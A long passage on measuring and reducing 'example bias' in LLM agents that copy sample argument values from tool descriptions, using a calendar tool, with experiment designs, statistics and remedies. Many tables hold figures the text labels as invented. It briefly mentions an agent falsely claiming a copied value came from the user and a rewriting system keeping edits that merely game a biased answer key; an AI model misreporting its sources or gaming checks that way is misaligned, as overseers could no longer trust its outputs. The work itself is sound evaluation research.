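The nudge experiments show that the presentation of options can decide choices that a user has left open. This makes example bias plausible in newer agents as well as old ones, but the experiments did not measure it. An example probably influences an agent less than a default or a suggestion with the same value, so the rates of 90% and above are a poor guide to how often an agent would copy a sample's 30 minutes. The effect of reasoning is harder to predict. It could weaken a sample's influence, as it did with the preselected groceries,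 or strengthen it if the agent treats the sample as evidence, as happened with the satisfaction label.

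## Measuring how far an example moves an agent

In its simplest form, the swap test compares two versions of a tool description. A full experiment also needs versions without example values, a check on how much the agent's actions vary when the description stays the same, and enough tasks. The design below uses `create_event`, and its results are invented.

### Five versions of one description

Each agent sees one of five descriptions of `create_event`. They share the same list of arguments and differ only in what follows it.

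| Version | Text after the list of arguments |
|---|---|
| No example | Neutral filler |
| Format in prose | "Write the start as year-month-day, then T, then hours and minutes. Write the duration as a whole number of minutes." |
| Placeholder | `create_event(title="TITLE", start="START", duration_minutes=MINUTES, visibility="VISIBILITY")`, with the same note on the date format |
| Example A | The original sample call, with 30 minutes and "public" |
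| Example B | The same call, with 45 minutes and "private" |

Half of the runs reverse the pairings in the examples, so that 30 minutes goes with "private" and 45 with "public". Otherwise the length in the example could affect an agent's choice of visibility without anyone being able to tell.

With every version, the agent receives two kinds of request. "Put a call with Dana on Tuesday afternoon" leaves the length and visibility open, so the agent's choice can reveal a bias. "Put a private 50-minute call with Dana on Tuesday at 2 pm" has one correct answer, and shows whether an example helps the agent make valid tool calls or overrides what the user wanted. The lengths in these specified requests should differ from those in both examples, because if they matched, an agent that copied the example would appear to have followed the request. Visibility has only two values, so half of the specified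 requests should ask for "public".

The neutral filler should make the descriptions about the same length, as it did in Wang's study of praise, and should contain no number that an agent could mistake for a duration. In half the runs, "private" should come before "public" in the arguments, and the tool's position among any other tools should also vary.

Wang's 64-token limit on responses would also cause problems here. The limit cut off 6% of responses while the model was still writing arguments (up to 53% in one condition). This did no harm in a study of tool choice, since the tool's name comes first, but it would cut off the argument values that need to be measured here.

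Each run should start a new session, because an agent's earlier calls also act as examples. A simulated calendar that always gives the same reply keeps the tool from adding variation. Running the five versions in shuffled order also helps, because if the provider updates the model halfway through, the update affects them all alike.

### What each comparison isolates

Suppose the underspecified requests produce these results.

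| Version | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | Another length | Invalid call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 16% | 8% | 56% | 20% |
| Format in prose | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0% |
| Placeholder | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0% |
| Example A (30 minutes) | 56% | 6% | 38% | 0% |
| Example B (45 minutes) | 11% | 51% | 38% | 0% |

The first two rows show the effect of the format information, which eliminates the invalid calls and makes every booking length more common in the same proportion. The placeholder also shows the layout of a call, but in this case that doesn't help any more than prose does. Example A adds real values, and 30-minute bookings rise from 20% with the placeholder to 56%.

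A developer who compared example A only with no example would see a rise of 40 points, from 16% to 56%. Four of those points come from the format information. With other data, the format information could explain the whole rise. An agent that didn't know whether the tool expected minutes or hours might keep asking the user, and any example would then lead to more bookings of every length, including 30 minutes.

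Comparing A with B avoids this problem because both examples teach the same format and differ only in their incidental values. If the agent books 30 minutes in 56% of calls after A and 11% after B, the difference comes from bias rather than information, as long as A and B suit the calendar equally well.

The placeholder is a useful baseline but not perfectly neutral, because a weak model might copy the word MINUTES into its call. The placeholder also has to go into the free text, because Anthropic's `input_examples` field accepts only valid sets of arguments.

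If the experiment finds a bias, two more versions could help explain it. Jhang gave models the same numbers under two framings, as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source, and subtracted one effect from the other. A developer could similarly label example A "values chosen at random" in one version and "typical values for this calendar" in the other. If the pull towards 30 disappeared under the first label, the agent was probably treating the example as evidence. If it persisted, the agent was more likely just copying.

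Another of Jhang's experiments suggests that such labels can matter. Models judged which of two everyday options was better for somebody. Marking one option as the status quo or the default, while stating that the mark was random, moved several models' judgements only a little on average. Advice from someone who had reviewed the person's circumstances moved them much more. But the models were judging other people's decisions, and they might respond differently when filling in an argument themselves.

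### The noise floor

An agent may make different calls when given the same prompt again. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, using simulated tools that included a calendar with a duration argument. To compare two calls, Yagubyan divided the number of argument values they shared by the number of distinct values across both. Two `create_event` calls that differ only in duration share three of five values, for a score of 0.6.

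The average score was 0.69. It was 0.72 on clearly specified tasks and 0.52 on ambiguous ones, so agents varied most where example bias is most likely. Part of this variation came from the choice of tools, since two runs that called different tools at the same step scored zero. The ambiguous tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow," were also vaguer than the request about Dana.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes its most probable token, doesn't remove the variation. According to research summarised in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), rounding errors, the hardware and the number of requests a server processes together can still change the output. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) adds that agents amplify these differences, because one different tool call changes everything after it.

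A low temperature can also distort the result. Suppose an agent chooses only between booking 30 and 45 minutes, and an example raises the probability of 30 from 40% to 48%. At temperature zero, the agent books 45 minutes every time, with or without the example, so the experiment misses the effect. If the example raises the probability from 48% to 52%, the agent switches from always booking 45 minutes to always booking 30. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) therefore advises researchers not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise. The experiment should use the same temperature the agent will have in real use.

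For models that answer without reasoning first, Miller recommends reading the probabilities directly where the provider reveals them. A researcher could record the probability of 30 right after `duration_minutes=`, which gives more information than a single sampled answer. That probability still depends on the title and start time the model has just written, so a few repeats are still useful.

The repeats can also show how large a gap chance alone produces. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compared two independent samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. For `create_event`, a researcher can randomly divide the ten calls that each task produced under example A into two groups of five. Any gap between the groups is due to chance, so a gap of the same size between A and B would be weak evidence that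 the two examples affect the agent differently.

The opposite check uses a change that should have an effect. Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical advice with a rising share of harmful answers, to see how small a shift the method could detect. A simple equivalent here is a sixth description with the instruction "Use 45 minutes if the user gives no length." If the experiment can't detect the effect of that instruction, it won't detect the effect of an example either.

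Kaplan's results are also a reason to test agents with reasoning both on and off. When one fine-tuned model reasoned before answering, its answers hardly showed the harmful training until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Reasoning might also hide an agent's habit of booking 30 minutes if it learned that habit from demonstrations.

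### Copy weight

A simple model of copying assumes that the agent copies the example's value in some share of calls, w, and otherwise chooses as it would have without the example. If p₀ is the rate of that value without the example and pₑ the rate with it, then:

pₑ = w + (1 − w) × p₀

Solving for w gives the copy weight:

w = (pₑ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

In the invented results, the agent chooses 30 minutes at a rate of 0.20 with the placeholder and 0.56 with example A. The copy weight is (0.56 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.45, as if the agent had copied the example in 45% of its calls. With 300 independent calls in each version, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.37 to 0.53.

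Dividing by 1 − p₀ corrects for calls that would have had the value anyway. If 80% of calls had lasted 30 minutes without the example, a rise to 89% would also give a copy weight of 0.45, although it would change only 9 calls in 100 instead of 36. The estimate also becomes less precise as p₀ approaches 1, because fewer calls are left to change. This is another reason to use an unusual value in the example.

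Under the same model, an agent that copies example B's 45 minutes with the same weight books 30 minutes only in the calls where it doesn't copy, at a rate of 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.11. The rate of 30-minute bookings with A exceeds the rate with B by 0.56 − 0.11 = 0.45, which equals the copy weight. The swap test can therefore estimate w without a neutral baseline, provided the agent copies both examples with the same weight.

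Real data could depart from this model. If the rate of 30-minute bookings stayed at 0.20 with example B, the example's 45-minute value would be replacing only lengths other than 30 minutes, which the model doesn't allow. The copy weight could also be negative if agents recognised 30 as a sample value and avoided it.

### The anchoring index

Copy weight misses calls that move towards an example's value without reaching it. In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced an anchoring index for estimates that people make after seeing either a high or a low number. It divides the difference between the median answers of the two groups by the difference between the two numbers. As with Jhang's scores, 0 means no effect and 1 means a full shift.

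Shifts are easier to see if the examples are far apart, so suppose one version of `create_event` has a 15-minute sample and another a 120-minute sample. For each task, the researcher averages the lengths of the agent's repeated calls, then takes the median over all tasks. If the medians are 30 and 51 minutes, the index is:

(51 − 30) / (120 − 15) = 21 / 105 = 0.20

Averaging first helps because agents mostly choose round lengths. The median of the individual calls could stay at 30 minutes in both versions even if a large minority of calls had moved.

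Jhang measured proportional changes by using logarithms of the answers and anchors. On that scale, going from 15 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 60 to 120. The same invented data then give ln(51/30) / ln(120/15), or about 0.26. Either measure is defensible, but a researcher who calculates both and reports only the larger result exaggerates the effect.

An index of 0.20 can come from partial shifts or from occasional copying. If the agent copied the example in a fifth of its calls and ignored it in the rest, average lengths would also differ by 21 minutes, a fifth of 105. To tell the two apart, the researcher can discard every call of exactly 15 or exactly 120 minutes from both versions. Under pure copying, the remaining calls for each task should have the same mix of lengths in both versions, so any difference is evidence of a partial shift. The researcher needs to discard both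 values from both versions because removing only the 15s from one and only the 120s from the other would itself create a difference.

The index can change a lot with the details of an experiment. Vaccaro (2026) calculated it for 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question, distance between anchors, way of presenting them and rule for handling outliers in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a single pair of sample lengths is a weak basis for a general claim. Valencia-Clavijo varied the anchors while keeping them 55 points apart, from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90. A calendar experiment could similarly use 15 and 60 minutes, 20 and 65, and 25 and 70.

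### Categories and sequences

Visibility has no numeric scale, so an anchoring index does not apply to it. Total variation distance compares two sets of proportions instead. The researcher adds up the absolute differences between the proportions in each category and halves the total. If 70% of calls are public after example A and 40% after example B, the distance is (0.30 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.30. At least 30% of the calls in one version would have to change category to match the other.

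With two categories, the measure equals the difference in the rate of public events. It is more useful when there are several categories. In the table of invented lengths, examples A and B differ by 45 percentage points in both the 30-minute and 45-minute columns and not at all in the others, which gives a distance of 0.45.

Total variation distance can't be negative, so chance alone makes it larger than zero. With 290 independent calls in each version and no true difference, the distance for visibility would average about 0.03. For titles, which could fall into dozens of categories, it would be much higher. To see what distances chance produces, a researcher can randomly relabel which calls came from A and which from B within each task, recalculate the distance, and repeat this a thousand times. The observed distance is convincing only if it exceeds nearly all of the distances from the relabeled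 calls.

For a sample workflow, the simplest measure is the share of runs that include the incidental step, such as `send_invitation`. Yagubyan's measure of sequence similarity compares the full order of calls. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. A run that calls `find_free_slot` and `create_event` scores 0.67 against one that also calls `send_invitation`. Repeated runs of the same task averaged 0.87, so an experiment on workflows would have less variation between runs than one on argument values.

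### How many tasks and calls

Suppose the experiment should be able to detect a rise in 30-minute bookings from 20% to 30%. The usual target is 80% power at the 5% significance level, meaning that if the rise is real, four out of five such experiments would find a significant difference. The number of independent calls needed for each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

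But repeated calls on the same task aren't independent. If an agent has booked 30 minutes for the call with Dana nine times, a tenth attempt adds little information. The intraclass correlation measures this dependence as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. With m calls per task and a correlation of ρ, the required number of calls grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. For ten calls per task and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the required number rises from 290 to about 1,600.

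| Calls per task | Tasks per version | Calls per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 2 | 218 | 435 |
| 5 | 174 | 870 |
| 10 | 160 | 1,600 |

Making ten calls per task instead of one reduces the number of tasks needed by 130 but adds about 1,300 calls. Even with unlimited repeats, the experiment would need 145 tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) also conclude that, for a fixed number of runs, adding tasks improves precision more than adding repeats. In their example of 400 runs, 100 tasks with four runs each gave a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

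A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. Mustahsan and colleagues measured values from 0.30 to 0.77 on two benchmarks, depending on the model and the type of question. With ten calls per task, that range corresponds to about 110 to 230 tasks. But they measured whether answers were correct, not which argument values agents chose, so a pilot study should estimate the correlation for `create_event` directly. The *CodeHealth* study chose the tasks for its repeated runs without looking at their results. Choosing tasks on which the agent had already behaved erratically would have overstated the variation.

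These figures assume that each version gets different tasks. Using the same tasks for every version requires fewer tasks, because a task that tends to produce 30-minute calls does so under both A and B, and the tendency cancels out when the researcher subtracts one result from the other. Miller's sample-size formula accounts for this. With an assumed correlation of 0.8 between the tasks' underlying rates under A and B, the requirement falls from 160 tasks with ten calls each to about 45.

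Repeating each task helps more in such a paired design because most of the remaining noise is random variation within tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives an example with a benchmark of 164 programming problems. In an unpaired comparison, two models had to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Pairing the problems and averaging over repeated answers reduced this to 2 to 4 points. For `create_event`, 45 tasks with ten calls each would be about as informative as 175 tasks with one call each. The second option uses fewer calls but requires writing 130 more requests.

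Those requests must be different tasks. "Put a call with Dana on Tuesday" and "Put a call with Sam on Wednesday" are nearly the same task, and counting them as two makes the result look more precise than it is. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question but treated the original question as the independent unit. Miller found that on one reading benchmark, with several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled once the calculation accounted for the grouping.

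An experiment on a single tool has the same problem. Even 10,000 calls to `create_event` would measure only the effect of the examples in that tool's description. Supporting a claim about tool documentation in general requires testing many tools, with the tool as the unit of analysis.

### Many comparisons

Five versions make ten pairs. With four arguments and two kinds of request, that is 80 tests for each model. If examples had no effect, about four of the 80 tests would still be significant at the 5% level, and a researcher who reported only those four could claim a strong bias.

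Holm's method corrects for the higher chance of a false positive when a researcher runs several tests. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. With four tests and p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.040, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two results pass. The third fails, so the fourth doesn't count either, although it is below its own threshold. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, applies the correction to every comparison, including any the user would have left out of the report. It also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.

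Running fewer tests is better still. The main question needs only two, comparing A with B on duration and on visibility, both with underspecified requests. Everything else can be exploratory. Vaccaro recommends that researchers publicly register such choices before they collect data, along with the exact prompts, the model versions, the rules for retries and invalid calls, and the number of prompts they tried in the pilot. Horton and colleagues objected that registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because a researcher can easily try hundreds of variants and report the one that worked.

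A registered plan can allow adjustments. It could state, for instance, that if more than 80% of calls with the placeholder last 30 minutes, example A will use a less common length.

It also helps to decide in advance how large an effect would matter. Jhang set such a threshold for each of 45 tests on several kinds of bias. Eleven tests showed an effect in a definite direction after correction, but only one effect was clearly above its threshold. A threshold also shows how informative a non-significant result is. Wang held back three sets of tasks for a final check of the praise results. No single kind of praise had a significant effect on these tasks after correction, but the test could reliably detect only effects of at least 16 to 26 points, so it could not rule out smaller ones.

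### Weighing the harm

A shift in visibility can do more harm than a shift in length, because nobody can undo the disclosure once colleagues have seen a public entry. Yagubyan calls variation in arguments "benign" because it did not predict whether agents completed their tasks. But the scoring could miss harmful choices. It checked only key values, such as a meeting's date, start time and title, and for one ambiguous task it accepted any call to the calendar.

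One remedy is to assign a penalty to each kind of unwanted outcome. Suppose 20 of every 100 requests concern sensitive meetings, which should be private, and the other 80 concern meetings that colleagues need to see. Suppose also that the agent doesn't distinguish between the two, and makes 70% of events public after example A and 40% after example B.

| Outcome per 100 requests | Example A | Example B |
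|---|---|---|
| Sensitive meeting made public | 14 | 8 |
| Open meeting made private | 24 | 48 |
| Total cost if exposure is twice as bad | 52 | 64 |
| Total cost if exposure is ten times as bad | 164 | 128 |

Example A is better if exposing a sensitive meeting is less than four times as bad as hiding an open one, and B is better if it is more. The total variation distance is 0.30 in either case. Because the weights given to these two errors can determine which example looks safer, researchers should set them before seeing the data and report results for a range of weights.

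### Model graders

A short program can read the duration and visibility from a call, so no human or AI needs to judge them. Other outcomes are harder to score, such as whether a title is suitable or whether the agent should have asked a question. Researchers often use another language model to score these, and the tool's example could then bias that model as well as the agent.

In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as judges of individual tool arguments. The judges tended to accept a value that matched one stated in their input and to reject one that didn't. On one benchmark, some correct values were defaults from the tool's schema that the user hadn't mentioned. Judges accepted these defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation, even though the schema they were shown listed the defaults.

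In a controlled test with four of the judges, the researchers hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value visible. All four usually ranked the visible wrong value above the correct one. The researchers then gave the judges a written reference for each argument and changed only the value it named. On two benchmarks with mistakes from real models, replacing the correct value in the reference with a wrong one lowered the judges' acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 points and raised their acceptance of wrong values by 20 to 58 points. The effect on wrong values was smaller on a third benchmark, where the researchers had generated the mistakes by rule.

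Ma and colleagues did not test frontier models, and the largest language model among their judges had 27 billion parameters. They also did not use a sample call as the reference. Still, a grader that reads the `create_event` description with example A may consider a 30-minute call with Dana correct and a 45-minute one doubtful. An agent that copies the example would then get a better score. Similarly, if a fixed answer key lists 30 minutes as the only correct length, Ma and colleagues' results suggest that a judge may reject 45, although the user would have been happy with either.

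Kaplan points out that a grader's errors cancel out in a comparison if they are the same on both sides. They would differ if the grader were given example A when scoring one group of calls and example B when scoring the other. The grader should therefore get a description with no example, and no indication of which version the agent was given. For open arguments, its instructions should give a rule such as "any length from 15 to 60 minutes is acceptable" rather than a single value.

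Ma and colleagues address this by having a separate model read the full history, without seeing the proposed value, and write what each argument should be and why. This improved the judges' accuracy on all three benchmarks. If the history doesn't determine a value, the model writes that it doesn't, which would be the right answer for the length of Dana's call. But this model also reads the tool's schema, and a sample call there could lead it to write "30 minutes" as the expected length, so the example should be removed from its input too.

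A researcher can check a grader with the same swap test used on the agent. The grader scores the same calls twice, once with example A in its input and once with example B, so any difference in the scores comes from the grader.

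## Changing documentation and software to reduce the bias

A developer who finds that agents copy the 30 minutes from the `create_event` example can change the description, the software that handles the calls, or both. Those who train the model can also change its training data. Several of the remedies below have raised agents' success rates in experiments. None of those experiments measured whether agents copied sample values less often, so the remedies' effect on example bias is mostly an inference.

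### Describing the format without a sample

The most direct remedy is to delete the sample call and describe the format in other ways. A type such as "whole number" rules out "half an hour", a pattern can require an ISO date, and a sentence can explain that the length is in minutes. The agent can then write a valid call without a sample value of 30 to copy.

For tools that take free text, OpenAI lets developers supply a regular expression that the model's text must match. In OpenAI's demonstration, the expression accepts times such as "August 7th 2025 at 10AM". The tool's description specifies a 24-hour format, which the expression doesn't allow, so even a careful developer can write a description and an expression that conflict. OpenAI also warns that under a badly designed grammar, a model may write text that is "syntactically valid" but "semantically wrong". Likewise, a pattern for `start`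 would guarantee a well-formed date but not the right Tuesday.

An enumerated list suits `visibility`, which has only two possible values. It would suit `duration_minutes` less well, because a list of 15, 30, 45 and 60 would prevent a user from booking 50 minutes and put four numbers in the prompt instead of one.

Removing sample calls may do little harm. Hasan and colleagues found no significant loss when they removed examples from thorough descriptions, and a newer experiment had a similar result. In *Lightweight Tool Probing*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a model try out tools in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software, and stored each call with the tool's response. They later showed some of these records to agents working on real tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, showing only the calls changed the success rate by −0.6 percentage points compared with showing nothing (95% interval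 −2.9 to 1.6). Showing calls with their responses raised it by 3.6 points over the calls alone. If a description has room for only one sample, a sample response may therefore be more useful than a sample call.

Prose works less well for conventions that are hard to put into words, such as which escalation level to assign to a software fault. In its earlier guide, Anthropic advised developers to add examples only after they had "fully fleshed out the description". Writing the description first makes it easier to see what still needs an example.

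A placeholder such as `duration_minutes=MINUTES` shows the layout of a call without suggesting a length, but agents can copy placeholders too. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) generates training conversations and has a model check each one for arguments that are "hallucinated or placeholders", so its developers evidently expected some. The server at least rejects a copied MINUTES, because it requires a whole number, but it accepts a copied TITLE as valid text, and the user would find an event called "TITLE" in the calendar. The server can reject that exact word, but it would then also refuse the rare user who wants it as a title.

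### Several examples at once

With several sample calls, no one value is the only candidate for copying. They cost few tokens, but the developer has to choose the set with care. If the samples run from 15-minute private events to 90-minute public ones, an agent could learn that long events are public. Four samples that combine each length with each visibility avoid this:

| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
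| 15 minutes | one sample | one sample |
| 90 minutes | one sample | one sample |

The titles and start times should vary independently of both arguments as well, which quickly becomes impractical for a tool with ten arguments.

Even a balanced set gives the agent information about length. An agent that treats the samples as the normal range might settle near the middle, as survey respondents did with the scales for television viewing. An agent might also prefer the last sample, and then the developer has only moved the bias. If a set includes unusual values to show what the tool can do, those values may have the most influence, as atypical examples did in surveys about food.

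No study seems to have tested whether varied examples make agents copy argument values less often. Anthropic and LiteLLM recommend using several examples, but their aim is to show agents how to call a tool correctly.

### Rotating the example

An application could instead show one sample call at a time and change it between requests. Suppose it rotates evenly through samples of 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and the agent copies each one with the weight of 0.45 estimated earlier from the invented results. Without a sample, the agent books 30 minutes in 20% of calls.

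As in the earlier calculation, the agent books 30 minutes in 56% of calls with the 30-minute sample and in 11% with any other sample. Each sample appears in a quarter of requests, so the overall share is:

(0.56 + 3 × 0.11) / 4 = 0.22

The share of 30-minute events therefore falls from 56% to about 22%, close to the 20% without a sample. The match is partly a coincidence, because rotation adds about 11 percentage points (0.45 / 4) to each of the four lengths, whether or not that length is common. The table includes invented shares for the other lengths.

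| Length | No sample | Always the 30-minute sample | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 15% | 8% | 20% |
| 30 minutes | 20% | 56% | 22% |
| 45 minutes | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| 60 minutes | 25% | 14% | 25% |
| 120 minutes | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Any other length | 28% | 15% | 15% |

Two-hour events are now six times as common as they would be without a sample, and 45-minute events are still too rare. The total variation distance from the first column falls from 0.36 to 0.17, so by this measure rotation removes about half of the distortion. Showing each length as often as the agent chooses it without a sample would remove all of the distortion. But a developer who knows those shares has already tested a description without a sample, and could use that description instead.

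Each individual tool call remains as biased as before. When the user asks for a call with Dana and the prompt contains the 120-minute sample, the agent has a 45% chance of copying it and booking two hours. The same request could produce a 15-minute booking on Monday and a two-hour booking on Thursday. The calendar's overall statistics would look normal, which makes the problem harder to notice.

Rotation is also a poor choice when one mistake is worse than another. In the earlier example, agents made 14 sensitive meetings public per 100 requests with the "public" sample and 8 with the "private" one. Alternating the samples gives an average of 11, so always using the "private" sample would expose fewer meetings.

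Rotating samples also adds a running cost, because providers charge less for text they have already processed and cached, and changing a sample in the tool list loses some of that saving. For the same reason, OpenAI advises developers who want to limit the available tools to leave the list unchanged. An application that rotates samples should probably do so between sessions, since an agent's earlier calls stay in the prompt and would mix with the new sample.

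Rotating the samples is more useful for measurement. If the application picks a sample at random and records which one it used, every underspecified request becomes part of a swap test under real conditions.

### Loading examples late

With OpenAI's tool search, an application can hold back a tool's full definition until the model looks for it, and Anthropic offers a similar `defer_loading` setting. If the sample call is in the part that loads later, it can't influence the agent's decision to look for the tool. But it then appears closer to the point where the agent fills in the arguments, and recency could make copying more likely.

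Waiting until a call has failed would keep most prompts free of examples. In the invented results, 20% of calls without any format information were invalid and 16% booked 30 minutes. Suppose the server answers each invalid call with the 30-minute sample, and agents then behave like those that saw it from the start. The share of 30-minute events would be:

0.16 + 0.20 × 0.56 = 0.27

That is less than half of the 56% from showing the sample to everyone. If the error message described the format in prose instead, the share would be 0.16 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.20, the same as with no sample values at all. This approach requires an extra call in one case out of five, and it doesn't prevent mistakes that pass validation. For example, an agent that writes 1 for a one-hour meeting creates a one-minute event and never gets an error message explaining the unit.

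Mao and colleagues tested a version of late loading on agents. At each step, their software searches stored records of calls to the available tools for words that also appear in the conversation, and adds at most three of the tools' responses to the prompt. It leaves out failed calls so that the agent doesn't copy mistakes. On 800 multi-step tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate rose from 41.75% to 49.75%, and it used about 9% more tokens. With EASYTOOL's descriptions, which include a sample scenario for each function, the agent did about as well (48.38%) but used twice as many tokens as the unmodified agent.

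But adding records at test time lowered the success rate by 3 to 5 points for three of four smaller models that the researchers had fine-tuned on successful runs from this system. One of the three completed a task without the records, but got stuck rereading an empty file when it had them. Choosing records because they resemble the current request could also encourage copying, as close matches did in the translation experiments of Malu and colleagues.

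### Labelling the values as arbitrary

A developer who keeps the sample can add a short note on which parts of it matter, such as "The date format is required. The title, length and visibility are arbitrary." This adds only a few tokens. The note should be specific, because a blanket statement that all sample values are meaningless would be wrong for Anthropic's weather examples, where the model is probably meant to learn from the pairing of Tokyo with celsius.

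Mao and colleagues attach a similar caution to their records, stating that all values are local to the sandbox. When they renamed every identifier in the records, Qwen3-8B's success rate on 200 file-system tasks changed by only half a point. The agent evidently didn't need the original values to benefit from the records, so a developer can replace real values in an example without making it less useful. But the result is little evidence of whether the caution works, because they didn't test the records without it, and an agent that copied a sandbox identifier would probably fail whether or not the identifier had been renamed.

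Other evidence suggests that labels are unreliable. In grading experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues, warning models to disregard an irrelevant note didn't reduce its effect. A label would probably help least when the model is just copying.

### Asking the user or naming a source

The agent could ask how long the call with Dana should be and whether colleagues may see it. The answers would supply details that the agent might otherwise take from an example, but a user who has to answer two questions per event may prefer to open the calendar and add it by hand. Asking makes more sense when a wrong guess would be serious or hard to undo. Telling the agent to ask may also not be enough, since the models in *Phare* tended to invent missing values.

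A less intrusive option is to have the agent state where each value came from. `create_event` could have an extra argument, `duration_source`, with the allowed values "user", "earlier result" and "own choice". It should come before `duration_minutes`, so that the model states the source before it writes the number. Anthropic advises developers to use such arguments to request a short explanation or supporting evidence. Requesting the model's step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal.

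An agent that copied 30 from the sample might falsely give "user" as the source, so software should check the stated source against the conversation. How strict this check should be is a matter of judgement, and two benchmarks for conversational agents set different standards. *CONFETTI* (2025) treats a value as hallucinated unless the conversation mentions it explicitly, and gives the example of an airport code that the system worked out itself. *EVA-Bench* (2026) also accepts simple arithmetic, reasonable inferences about categories, and defaults that are standard for the tool.

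For the call with Dana, the strict rule would flag the 30 minutes and "public", but also the two o'clock start, which is a sensible reading of "afternoon". The lenient rule would accept the start time but might also accept the 30 minutes, especially if the checking model sees the sample call and treats half an hour as standard. *EVA-Bench* also has separate severity guidance for invented values in harmless lookups and in calls that change something. A calendar could likewise check `create_event` strictly and searches for free time leniently.

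### Leaving less for the model to fill in

OpenAI advises developers not to make a model fill in arguments that the software already has. If a customer has selected an order in a menu, the model doesn't need to give the refund tool an order number, because code can supply it. The same approach works for preferences. If the user has set a usual meeting length in the calendar, the server can apply it whenever the agent leaves out `duration_minutes`, and the sample call then doesn't affect the result.

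Making an argument optional and giving it a default value is the only remedy that can take the choice away from the model entirely, but it requires changing the tool and choosing a sensible default. A default meeting length of 30 minutes, for example, would be too short for a planning workshop. Some agents also fill in optional arguments without a reason, which overrides the default.

OpenAI recommends combining tools that are always called in sequence. A calendar could check for conflicts inside `create_event`, so sample workflows wouldn't need to include that step. Sending invitations should stay separate, since not every event needs them.

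*AT-AT* (2026) provides some evidence for changing tools' code as well as their descriptions. It presents a system that improves tools using records of agents' work. In every domain except retail, a version that could edit only the descriptions did substantially worse than one that could also edit the code. The comparison measured task success rather than bias.

Software can also flag echoes, which are values that match the sample and have no source in the conversation. An echo is stronger evidence of copying when the agent would rarely choose that value otherwise. In the invented results, 56% of open calls lasted 30 minutes with the sample, and copying accounted for 45 percentage points of that, so about 80% of the flags would be right (0.45 / 0.56). If the sample lasted 25 minutes, a length the agent would otherwise choose 1% of the time, almost 99% would be right. However, any copies of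 an unusual value that reach the user will look odder.

If the application repeats each flagged call with the sample removed from the prompt, it overcorrects. The agent books 30 minutes in 20% of the repeated calls, so the final share of 30-minute bookings is 0.56 × 0.20 = 11%, well below the 20% it would have chosen without any sample. This happens because the application also repeats calls in which the agent would have picked 30 minutes anyway. Removing the sample from the start gives the right share and avoids the repeated calls. Echo flags are better for deciding when to ask the user or apply a stored preference, though they don't detect anchoring.

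### Descriptions that software rewrites

Companies with hundreds of tools may not edit each description by hand. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that rewrites the descriptions an agent uses to choose among its skills, based on requests that went to the wrong skill. The system matched the quality of manual tuning and took 3.8 minutes for one skill, compared with 120 by hand. Such systems could spread example bias as easily as remove it, because the quickest way to fix a failed call is often to add an example based on that call.

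*Verification-Guided Context Optimization for Tool Calling via Hierarchical LLMs-as-editors* (Li, You and colleagues, 2025) describes VGCO, a system from Amazon that uses failed calls to improve arguments as well as tool choice. One language-model editor improves the text used to search for tools, another the tool descriptions, and a third the argument descriptions. Each editor sees failed calls alongside the correct answers, and the system keeps an edit only if it improves results on a set of validation requests.

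The test used the 100 most common tools in a public dataset, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the agent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the editor. Rewriting the documentation raised the share of calls with correct arguments from 57.5% to 74.0%. It raised the combined score for finding the tool, choosing it and filling in its arguments from 32.5% to 61.0%. An earlier rewriting system, DRAFT, reached 56.3%.

The published rewrites also show how details of past cases get into a description. The original description of a tool that checks whether numbers are powers of two listed no arguments. The new one gives "a list like [8192, 16384]" as its example, and both numbers come from the accompanying request. For a tool that calculates electric fields, the request mentions a charge of 5 coulombs, and the new text for that argument ends with "Example: 5". A rewritten tool for locating internet addresses now includes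 postal codes by default, and the accompanying request is for postal codes.

These values do no harm when users specify their own, as the benchmark's users do, so the validation step, which scores each call against one correct answer, is unlikely to catch the problem. When requests leave the value open, validation could even make the bias worse. If the answer key for a calendar always gave 30 minutes, an edit that steered agents towards 30 would improve the score, and the system would keep it.

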